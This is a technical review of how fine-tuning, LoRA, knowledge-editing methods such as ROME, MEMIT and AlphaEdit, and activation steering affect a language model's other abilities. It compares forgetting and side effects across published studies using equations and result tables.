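Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The table shows four ways to answer it and each new model's KL divergence from the original, in natural-log units.

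| Model | A | B | C | Correct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Drop C and rescale the rest | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

All three changed models are perfect on the new task, but they sit at very different distances from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the smallest possible divergence:

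$$q^* = \arg\min_q \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{such that } q \text{ is always correct}$$

where $p$ is the original model. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest perfect model, under conditions that a real transformer doesn't strictly satisfy. SFT goes wherever its examples lead. If the person writing them happens to prefer B, the model ends up at 2.30.

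GRPO also differs from SFT by learning from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that learned from wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues tested another possible explanation, the explicit KL penalty that developers often add to reinforcement learning. Removing it made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction-following.

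They also found a more efficient way to get most of the benefit. In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, then trains on the correct ones. This method matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. When the model wrote its answers only once, before training began, it forgot a great deal.

That last result is puzzling, because keeping only the original model's correct answers is exactly the "drop C and rescale" recipe, which in theory should change the model least. The model was probably trained repeatedly on too few answers, at most five per prompt, so it learned those particular answers instead of the probabilities behind them. It did end up far from the original model. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, the KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

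A model also stays closer to its original behavior when the new task is close to what it can already do. Chen and colleagues modelled old and new skills as two humps in a probability distribution. In their simulation, the reinforcement learning objective moved the new hump onto the target and left the old one alone, while the SFT objective took probability from the old hump to cover the target. When they moved the target further away, reinforcement learning began to damage the old hump too. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already produces, so it has no correct answers to make more likely if the model never produces one.

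### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and propose a law. They claim that one number predicts forgetting whatever the training method, namely the divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

If this is right, a developer can estimate the damage without testing any of the old skills.

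The strongest evidence that divergence predicts forgetting comes from a toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. The divergence between its outputs on digits before and after the further training explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$). The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%, and the size of the activation change 52% to 55%. When the researchers used SFT with the perfectly accurate labels that minimised the divergence, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

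In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the rest to noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in their own models, which explains about 27% of the variation. Pooling their tasks may have weakened the correlation, because the divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times those on the other tasks. But even within a single task, lower divergence did not always mean less forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B diverged less when it trained on its own early answers to MMLU questions than when it trained on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), yet it forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). The divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT well but seems much less reliable at ranking two versions of SFT.

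Even so, the toy result is one more reason not to assume that frozen weights protect a steered model's abilities, since how far the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly.

RLHF is an intermediate case. It trains on the model's own outputs, so it should share some of the protection against forgetting, but it does not use rewards that a program can check, as both experiments did. InstructGPT still showed an alignment tax, and the image model studied by Meral and colleagues lost much of its colour and variety after reinforcement learning on human preference. Whether steering preserves capabilities better than fine-tuning therefore depends on the type of fine-tuning. The claim is most plausible for SFT on narrow data, and much less plausible for reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, which caused almost no damage in these tests.

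### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA confines the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, which might limit the harm it does. Earlier studies found that it did less harm than full fine-tuning, at least on mathematics and code, but models trained with it also learned less of the new task, and a model that learns less usually forgets less.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by comparing the two methods at equal accuracy on six classification tasks. They used RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that fills in missing words. On every task, full fine-tuning worsened the model's predictions on its original training text more than LoRA did. LoRA also caused less forgetting when LLaMA2-7B was trained on code or mathematics.

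They then looked for where LoRA's remaining damage came from. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the input's component along a direction $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along a direction $u_i$. Full fine-tuning left the strongest pieces, those with the largest singular values, nearly unchanged, while LoRA introduced some new ones among them. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction in the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every direction in the original matrix is below some threshold, such as 0.5.

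One way to test whether intruders cause forgetting is to weaken the strongest one in each matrix and leave everything else unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, trained on mathematics with a rank of 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When an original direction of similar strength was weakened instead, forgetting got worse. This suggests that the intruders cause a good part of LoRA's forgetting.

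They can't be the whole story of forgetting, though. Full fine-tuning created almost no intruders and still forgot more.

### When intruders appear

Intruders also explain why LoRA sometimes causes more forgetting than full fine-tuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised LoRA's learning rate, RoBERTa acquired more intruders and eventually forgot more than it did with full fine-tuning, without a matching gain in accuracy on the new task. They also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. Each task added intruders, and the model forgot the earlier tasks faster than it did with full fine-tuning.

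Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears. The critical strength depends on the singular values of the original matrix. For a square matrix with $p$ of them, it is

$$\bar\theta = \left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z_0}{z_0^2 - \sigma_i^2}\right]^{-1}$$

where $z_0$ is a number just above the largest singular value. Multiplying a LoRA by a strength $s$ should produce an intruder once $s$ exceeds

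$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\text{strength of the LoRA's largest piece}}$$

If $\bar\theta$ is 1.3 and the largest piece has a strength of 2, then $s^*$ is 0.65, so this LoRA's normal strength of 1 exceeds the threshold.

Across 9,840 tests on 18 LoRAs, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold 82% of the time. Assigning every matrix in a LoRA the same median value does just as well (83%), but that requires measuring the median first, and the formula also has some success in ranking the matrices. In practice, the formula is useful as a warning of intruders, which appeared in 91% of Mistral 7B's matrices and none of OLMo-2's under a common LoRA recipe with a rank of 256.

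A developer can act on that warning by lowering the learning rate. Halving it for Mistral cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. The rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text shrank from 4.71 to 1.12, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Using the original LoRA to represent fine-tuning would therefore have biased the comparison in favor of steering. Halving the learning rate did almost nothing for Qwen, which was already well below its threshold.

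Full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its change across many directions, each of them weak. The update covered the equivalent of about 385 directions in Qwen and about 345 in Llama, and its strongest component reached less than 1% of the critical strength. This explains why full fine-tuning produces no intruders, but not why it still causes forgetting.

### Where the studies disagree

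The best recent support for LoRA comes from *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026), which compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. The study chose a learning rate for each method separately and repeated each run three times. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings: four of six in mathematics, both in coding and three of four in image generation. In the smallest Qwen setup, the selection procedure picked a high learning rate for LoRA, which then forgot the most of the six methods, consistent with the pattern above.

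The coding results for Llama 3.1 8B show the downside of the lower forgetting. Forgetting here is the rise in average loss on Wikipedia text, multiplied by 1,000. DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA, and OFT and HRA rotate the original weights.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 10.7 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 13.5 |
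| HRA | 35.6% | 55.6% | 15.1 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 22.6 |
| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 25.0 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 43.0 |

On HumanEval+, the methods that learned more mostly forgot more, so LoRA's low forgetting may be partly due to its modest learning. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA despite learning slightly less.

None of the six methods is full fine-tuning, so this study doesn't show whether LoRA is better. Liu and Niehues (2025) compared the two on Qwen2.5-7B in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. They trained the model to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested it on language pairs missing from the training data, where LoRA had no clear advantage over full fine-tuning.

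Both kinds of result may be right, because they measure different losses. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked mainly at general text and skills unrelated to the new task, while Liu and Niehues looked at the skills most closely related to it. A model trained on German paired only with English can learn to produce English whenever the input is German, which interferes with translating German into Czech. A LoRA that learns the task well will probably learn this habit too, because it is part of what the training teaches. The amount of data had a clearer effect, with slight forgetting at 12,000 sentences per language pair and severe forgetting at 1.2 million.

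### Why the old skills suffer, and which come back

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on one task disrupts others, but Li, Lu and Liu found a clue when they returned groups of directions in the trained weights to their original values. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting the most for all six methods. General language ability seems to depend heavily on those directions, so changing them to suit a new task damages that ability. PiSSA, which starts training in those directions, caused a lot of forgetting.

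Whether a developer can reverse the forgetting without losing the new skill depends on the model. Restoring the strongest directions lowered accuracy in mathematics by about one point for Qwen's LoRA and about 27 points for Llama's. In Llama, then, the new skill and the lost ability relied on the same part of the weights, much as a steering vector for one behaviour can disturb another when their directions overlap.

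Some apparent forgetting can be reversed without changing the weights. Harmon and colleagues measured a lot of forgetting in Qwen's coding models when they asked plain questions, which the models sometimes answered before going on to write code. They measured much less when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format. Chen and colleagues cite other work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to erase. In these cases, the model still had the knowledge but had stopped using it in the usual circumstances.

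The wording of the training data can prevent some forgetting. Liu and Niehues trained a small Qwen model to translate, naming the output language either in an ordinary instruction or with a special code. For output languages missing from the training data, its average quality score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions and fell to 60.9 with codes.

Averaging the trained weights with the original ones is less dependable. Researchers had reported that averaging reduced the alignment tax, but Harmon and colleagues found no consistent benefit from blending two versions of a model. One of their blends repeated words and phrases, usually without reaching an answer.

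Losses that a better prompt can recover still matter when a fine-tuned model is in use, because a user who types a plain question still gets the worse answer. They matter less for judging whether training destroyed knowledge. A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning should therefore ask both models each question twice, once plainly and once with worked examples in the prompt.

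## Knowledge editing and the damage from repeated edits

Knowledge editing often changes a single matrix to alter a single fact, so one edit by a good method usually causes much less forgetting than fine-tuning. But a developer who needs one correction generally needs hundreds more, and most editing methods badly damage the model after a few dozen to a few thousand edits.

### How ROME changes one fact

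Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the vectors for the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one at a time. The activations that most helped the model recover the answer included a group in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of that group's effect came from the feed-forward blocks.

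ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of such a block as a store of facts. The block's nonlinear step turns the subject into a vector $k$, called the key. The matrix turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which carries the model's stored information about the subject, and the block adds this value to the residual stream.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes its key $k_*$, averaged over 50 short random texts that end in its name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A KL penalty on the prompt "Space Needle is a" keeps the model's general idea of the subject intact. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

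$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from Wikipedia text. The change has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA. The edited matrix changes the outputs for the keys in $K$ less than any other matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, measured by total squared error.

It still disturbs them, though. The output for any other key $k$ shifts by a fraction of the intended change:

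$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose the matrix stores four facts under the key $(1, 0)$ and one under $(0, 1)$, and the new fact has the key $(1, 1)$. The next table compares ROME with a simpler update that leaves out $C$.

| Key | Facts stored there | Share of the change, without $C$ | Share of the change, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, the new fact | 1 | 100% | 100% |
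| $(1, 0)$ | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 50% | 80% |

ROME protects the four facts in one direction by letting the edit disturb the single fact in the other. This tradeoff is sensible for one edit, but each further edit repeats it.

The results for single edits were very good. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset, in which each edit replaces a true fact with a false one. An edit succeeds if the model afterwards gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The dataset also includes neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects for which the old answer is still right.

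| GPT-2 XL | New fact preferred | Preferred on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME matched fine-tuning on the target effect and lost only 2.7 points on neighbouring facts. Human raters found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the capped fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency score. The edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's famous landmark.

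### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If $K_1$ holds the new keys, $V_1$ the values they should retrieve, and $K_0$ the keys of knowledge to preserve, the update to one layer is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\left(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

MEMIT's change to each layer is a compromise between fitting the new facts and preserving the old ones, so it does neither exactly. After changing one layer, MEMIT collects the keys again for the next, because the change alters the inputs to later layers.

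Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the compromise. They multiply each update by a projection matrix $P$, which deletes the part of the update that acts on directions the preserved keys use. The remainder satisfies

$$\Delta P\,K_0 = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If every stored key had the form $(a, b, 0)$, for example, AlphaEdit would write new facts using only the third coordinate. A new key $(1, 1, 1)$ would retrieve its new value, and the stored keys would still retrieve their old ones. Another term in AlphaEdit's objective protects facts written by earlier edits.

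The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the equation. Real keys have at least a small component in every direction, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the preserved keys have very little component along it, and the number of such directions is finite. They also estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so the guarantee does not cover facts missing from that sample.

### How the damage builds up

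Suppose each edit shifts the output for some unrelated key by 1% of its length. After 1,000 edits, the output will have moved by about 32% of its length if the shifts point in random directions, or by ten times its length if they all point the same way.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, similarly measured how far repeated edits move a model's weights. After 15 ROME edits, the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL was seven times as far from the original as after one. The factor would be about four if the edits pointed in random directions and 15 if they all pointed in the same direction. The share of entries that had changed by more than 7.7% of their value rose from 20% after one edit to 73% after 15.

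They also ran the first broad test of how editing affects general abilities. They applied four editors to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, then tested the models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including school mathematics, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as edits accumulated. A single edit with Knowledge Neurons, which alters the few neurons most closely tied to a fact, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task.

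That edit changed less than 1% of the weights, so even a small, local weight change can cause damage. A strong effect on the target fact doesn't explain the damage either, because Knowledge Neurons raised the preference for the new fact only from 22.2% to 28.7% when Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL.

Other studies tested larger numbers of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J in sequence and found that the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily and earlier edits faded. However, MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods could make only dozens of edits without hurting performance. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, the models' knowledge was severely damaged.

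AlphaEdit did far better. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100.

| Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits | New fact preferred | Preferred on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each score comes from comparing two probabilities, so a model that had lost all its knowledge and chose at random would get about 50% in every column. ROME and MEMIT score close to that, while AlphaEdit scores well above it. AlphaEdit's scores on six general tasks also held up through 3,000 edits, while the other editors' scores fell towards zero by 2,000. But it lost 22 points on neighbouring facts, which a developer might have expected its guarantee to protect.

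Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also got worse at judging which requests to refuse. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL started with lower scores and declined less. AlphaEdit failed outright on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

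One of Suresh and Hariharan's results is suspicious. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new facts 48% to 49% of the time, about what guessing would give, yet at 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 98%. Permanent damage would not have reversed, so part of the dip may be a fault in the evaluation, which they do not rule out. The steady fall in Llama's benchmark scores is better evidence that the protection runs out.

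### Testing editors as users would

Even the single-edit results look weaker under realistic conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to questions it had got wrong. The edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% on the field's usual tests. Two methods' especially low scores reduced the average, but ROME still reached only 58.5%.

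The usual tests make it easier for an edited model to succeed. They feed it the correct answer word by word, check only whether it predicts each next piece, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. An edited model that named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name would still get a perfect score. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama 3 8B write its own answers and stop on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

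Single edits had only minor effects on answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then made 1,000 edits to each of three models, one at a time. The table gives the range across the models.

| Method | Edited questions answered correctly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0–2.8% |
| MEMIT | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 22.9–53.1% | 0.4–20.4% |
| GRACE | 1.5–2.2% | 100% |

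GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved all of the model's capabilities but changed almost nothing, much like a steering vector at zero strength. Yang and colleagues used a repaired version of ROME, so their result is not due to a known fault in the original code that caused sudden collapses. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the repair prevents these collapses but not the slow decline.

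### Fine-tuning as an editor

Surprisingly, plain fine-tuning, which editing researchers had long dismissed, did better in that table than the specialised weight editors. Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They noticed that editing studies had been fine-tuning in an odd way, training on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moving on to the next and never going back.

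When Llama 3 8B learned 1,000 facts this way, it recalled 96% of the last fifth but only 51% of the first. Going through the whole set several times, as ordinary training does, was alone enough to raise recall to between 97% and 99% for every fifth. General ability was still well below the original model's, but averaging each update over a batch of facts recovered much of the loss.

Yang and colleagues then limited training to one matrix or one layer and compared the result with specialised editing methods after 3,000 edits. Recall is the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly when it writes freely. Ability is the average score on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

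| Method | Llama 3 8B: recall | Llama 3 8B: ability | Mistral 7B: recall | Mistral 7B: ability | Qwen2.5 7B: recall | Qwen2.5 7B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 25.7 | 24.3% | 18.1 | 39.6% | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 54.7 | 3.3% | 15.1 | 2.7% | 16.3 |
| Localised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 57.0 | 98.9% | 42.7 | 98.9% | 59.1 |

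Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the target and almost no side effects on these benchmarks. After 100,000 fine-tuning edits, a 72-billion-parameter model recalled 99.8% of them, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains on all the facts together, so a developer who receives corrections one by one has to keep the old ones and retrain each time. Yang and colleagues also chose which weights to train partly by checking results on three of the five benchmarks. AlphaEdit's failure on Qwen may be partly due to its settings, since Suresh and Hariharan got it to work well on a smaller Qwen model. Fine-tuning's recall also dropped on reworded questions, to 75.8% for Llama on this dataset and to 33.2% on CounterFact, where AlphaEdit reached 39.9%. The overall result is still convincing, and it agrees with *Model Editing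 by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), which found that lightly modified fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors when there were many facts to change.

ROME wrecks the model and localised fine-tuning doesn't, even though both can confine their changes to a single matrix, so the size of the region changed can't explain the difference. The number of separate updates seems to matter more. Fitting all the facts together can produce one change that suits them all, whereas adding them in turn loses a little of everything else each time. MEMIT followed the same pattern in the *Mirage* tests, working best when it made all its edits in one batch and getting sharply worse as the batches shrank.

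If a study used 1,000 successive ROME edits to represent weight changes, almost any steering vector would look harmless by comparison. Another option for updating a model's knowledge is retrieval, which looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025) found that retrieval far outperformed ROME, MEMIT and other editors, though it required more computation per answer.

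### Editing facts by steering

Steering can change facts too. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, start by having a language model write about 100 paraphrases of the fact, and for some tests also its logical consequences. If the edit changes who the US president is, for example, the answer to "The son of the US president is" should change as well. They record the model's last-layer activations on these prompts, first as they stand and then with extra text that makes the model give the new answer. From the two sets of activations they compute a rule

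$$h' = Ah + b$$

that gives the old activations the same average and the same spread as the new ones. In one dimension, if the old activations average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, then $A = 3$ and $b = 4$. An activation of 3 moves to 13. Difference-of-means steering would add 8 to everything and move it to 11.

With the full rule, Llama 2 7B gave the new answer for 82.0% of paraphrases, compared with 40.7% with a constant vector.

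SAKE is a form of conditional steering. It applies the rule only when a prompt is close enough to the centre of the stored examples, so any harm to unrelated facts comes from applying the rule to unrelated prompts by mistake. A looser threshold catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts.

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) retested SAKE on 120 edits from each of two datasets. The next table compares their figures for Llama 2 7B with the original ones. The bottom five rows come from Popular, a dataset about well-known people and things. ROME made one edit at a time in both studies.

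| Test | ROME, Scialanga | SAKE, Scialanga | ROME, Cao | SAKE, Cao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: new fact | 100% | 97.7% | 100% | 98% |
| CounterFact: paraphrases | 68.2% | 82.0% | 81% | 83% |
| CounterFact: unrelated facts kept | 93.5% | 85.6% | 91% | 84% |
| Popular: new fact | – | – | 99% | 47% |
| Popular: two-step reasoning, first kind | 27.5% | 44.3% | 20% | 13% |
| Popular: two-step reasoning, second kind | 8.3% | 27.6% | 4% | 24% |
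| Popular: other names for the subject | 47.7% | 53.3% | 73% | 63% |
| Popular: other facts about the subject kept | 29.9% | 56.9% | 53% | 48% |

On CounterFact, ROME and SAKE have nearly the same effect on the target fact, so their side effects can be compared fairly. ROME kept 7 to 8 points more of the unrelated facts in both studies, though the two methods were about level on GPT-2 XL. In the retest, SAKE's lead on paraphrases shrank from 14 points to 2, and its advantage on logical consequences held for only one of the two kinds of reasoning. On Popular, SAKE made the edit itself less than half the time.

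SAKE's clearest gain is that the model keeps an edit more often when a prompt casts doubt on the new fact. Under such prompts, the steered Llama still gave the new answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the ROME-edited one. Cao and colleagues found almost the same gap.

Steering the middle and late layers instead of the last one raised success on Popular from 47% to 82%, but the model kept only 33% of its other facts about the same subject, down from 48%.

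Steering has an advantage when a model has many edits, because each rule is separate and the operator can delete one without changing the others. But errors from the detectors can also accumulate. If each detector wrongly fired on 0.1% of unrelated prompts, independently of the rest, then with 1,000 edits at least one detector would fire on 63% of unrelated prompts. Cao and colleagues describe large-scale editing by steering as an open challenge.

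## Direct comparisons at a measured target effect

ROME and SAKE changed the target fact almost equally often on CounterFact, so their side effects can be compared directly. Such comparisons between steering and fine-tuning are rare when the target is a behaviour rather than a fact. The largest so far is in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), which introduced the SteerScope test suite.

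### How SteerScope measures both effects

SteerScope compared 23 methods, including many kinds of steering as well as LoRA, SFT and prompting. It tested them on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, two open chat models with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a model asked for a pancake recipe should mention the bridge.

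The team used 500 concepts from a public list of features in the Gemma models. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept. SFT takes far more computing power than the other methods, so the team ran it on only 20 concepts.

GPT-4o-mini scored the target effect by rating how clearly the concept appeared in an answer, from 0 to 2. The same judge rated whether the answer was relevant to the request and whether it was fluent. Nine further measures came from standard tests: MMLU, language understanding, easy mathematics problems, precise instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The team combined all eleven side effects into one number:

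$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{\text{range of measure } j}$$

A value of 0.10 means that the model lost an average of ten percentage points per measure.

No steering method had a larger target effect than prompting without also having larger combined side effects. For prompting, another model writes an instruction for each concept, and the software puts that instruction before the user's request. The best steering method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with combined side effects of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.12. A-PSR is a learned steering method that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. Learned steering generally did better than difference-of-means steering and other methods that need no training.

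This result doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. The team drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both target effect and side effects. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

A serious loss on one measure can still have little effect on the average. If a model lost 55 points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere, its combined score would be only 0.05. Gains on one measure also cancel losses on another. The ranking of the methods varied by measure, especially for refusals of harmless requests.

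### What each point of target effect costs

SteerScope's cross-language test includes exact English results for both steering and fine-tuning, on 50 concepts (13 and 15 for supervised fine-tuning). For every method with an adjustable strength, SteerScope used the setting that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. Dividing the relevance lost by the concept score gained shows roughly how much relevance a method loses per point of target effect.

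| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: lost per point | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.12 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.28 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.23 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.37 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.14 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.35 | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.32 |
| SFT | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.58 | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.61 |
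| Difference-of-means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.83 |

LoReFT is a version of ReFT, the learned steering method that Adila and Cooper used for comparison. With LoReFT and A-PSR, both models lost less capability per point of target effect than with SFT. Difference-of-means steering, the method behind most of the early claims about preserved capabilities, caused the largest loss, three to four times that of LoRA. LoRA caused less loss than A-PSR on the smaller model and more on the larger one.

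The ratio assumes that the cost grows in proportion to the target effect, which is probably wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that damage from gentle steering grows roughly with the square of the strength. Suppose A-PSR's cost grew with the square of its concept gain. Turning it down on the smaller model until it matched LoRA's gain of 1.078 would then reduce its relevance loss to

$$0.484 \times \left(\frac{1.078}{1.312}\right)^2 \approx 0.33$$

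LoRA lost 0.304, so A-PSR's lead on that model would almost disappear. A-PSR's lead on the larger model is safer, because it gained far more than LoRA for nearly the same loss. Difference-of-means steering would look even worse under this assumption, because its capability loss relative to target effect was measured at a small effect and would rise with a larger one.

Some pairs of methods had about the same target effect, so their losses can be compared directly, without a ratio. On the smaller model, SFT and LoReFT each gained about 1.2 points, but SFT lost 0.685 points of relevance and LoReFT lost 0.420. On the larger model, SFT and LoRA each gained between 0.8 and 0.9 points, but SFT lost nearly three times as much relevance as LoRA. The SFT figures come from so few concepts that an unusually hard or easy set could have shifted them.

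Relevance is also a narrow measure. The judge checked only whether an answer was on topic, so a false answer could still get full marks. LoRA, A-PSR, SFT and difference-of-means steering rank in the same order by loss of fluency as by loss of relevance, including the reversal between LoRA and A-PSR. But neither measure shows whether the model lost any knowledge.

### The same methods in other languages

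The SteerScope team then repeated the test with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without adjusting the methods. They combined concept, relevance and fluency ($C$, $I$ and $F$) into an overall score, the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The score is zero if any of the three is zero. Retention is the score's average improvement across the four other languages, divided by its improvement in English.

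| Method | 2B: retention | 2B: relevance lost per point, other languages | 9B: retention | 9B: relevance lost per point, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100% | 0.19 | 95% | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 92% | 0.42 | 94% | 0.52 |
| A-PSR | 92% | 0.44 | 96% | 0.19 |
| LoReFT | 79% | 0.52 | 80% | 0.53 |
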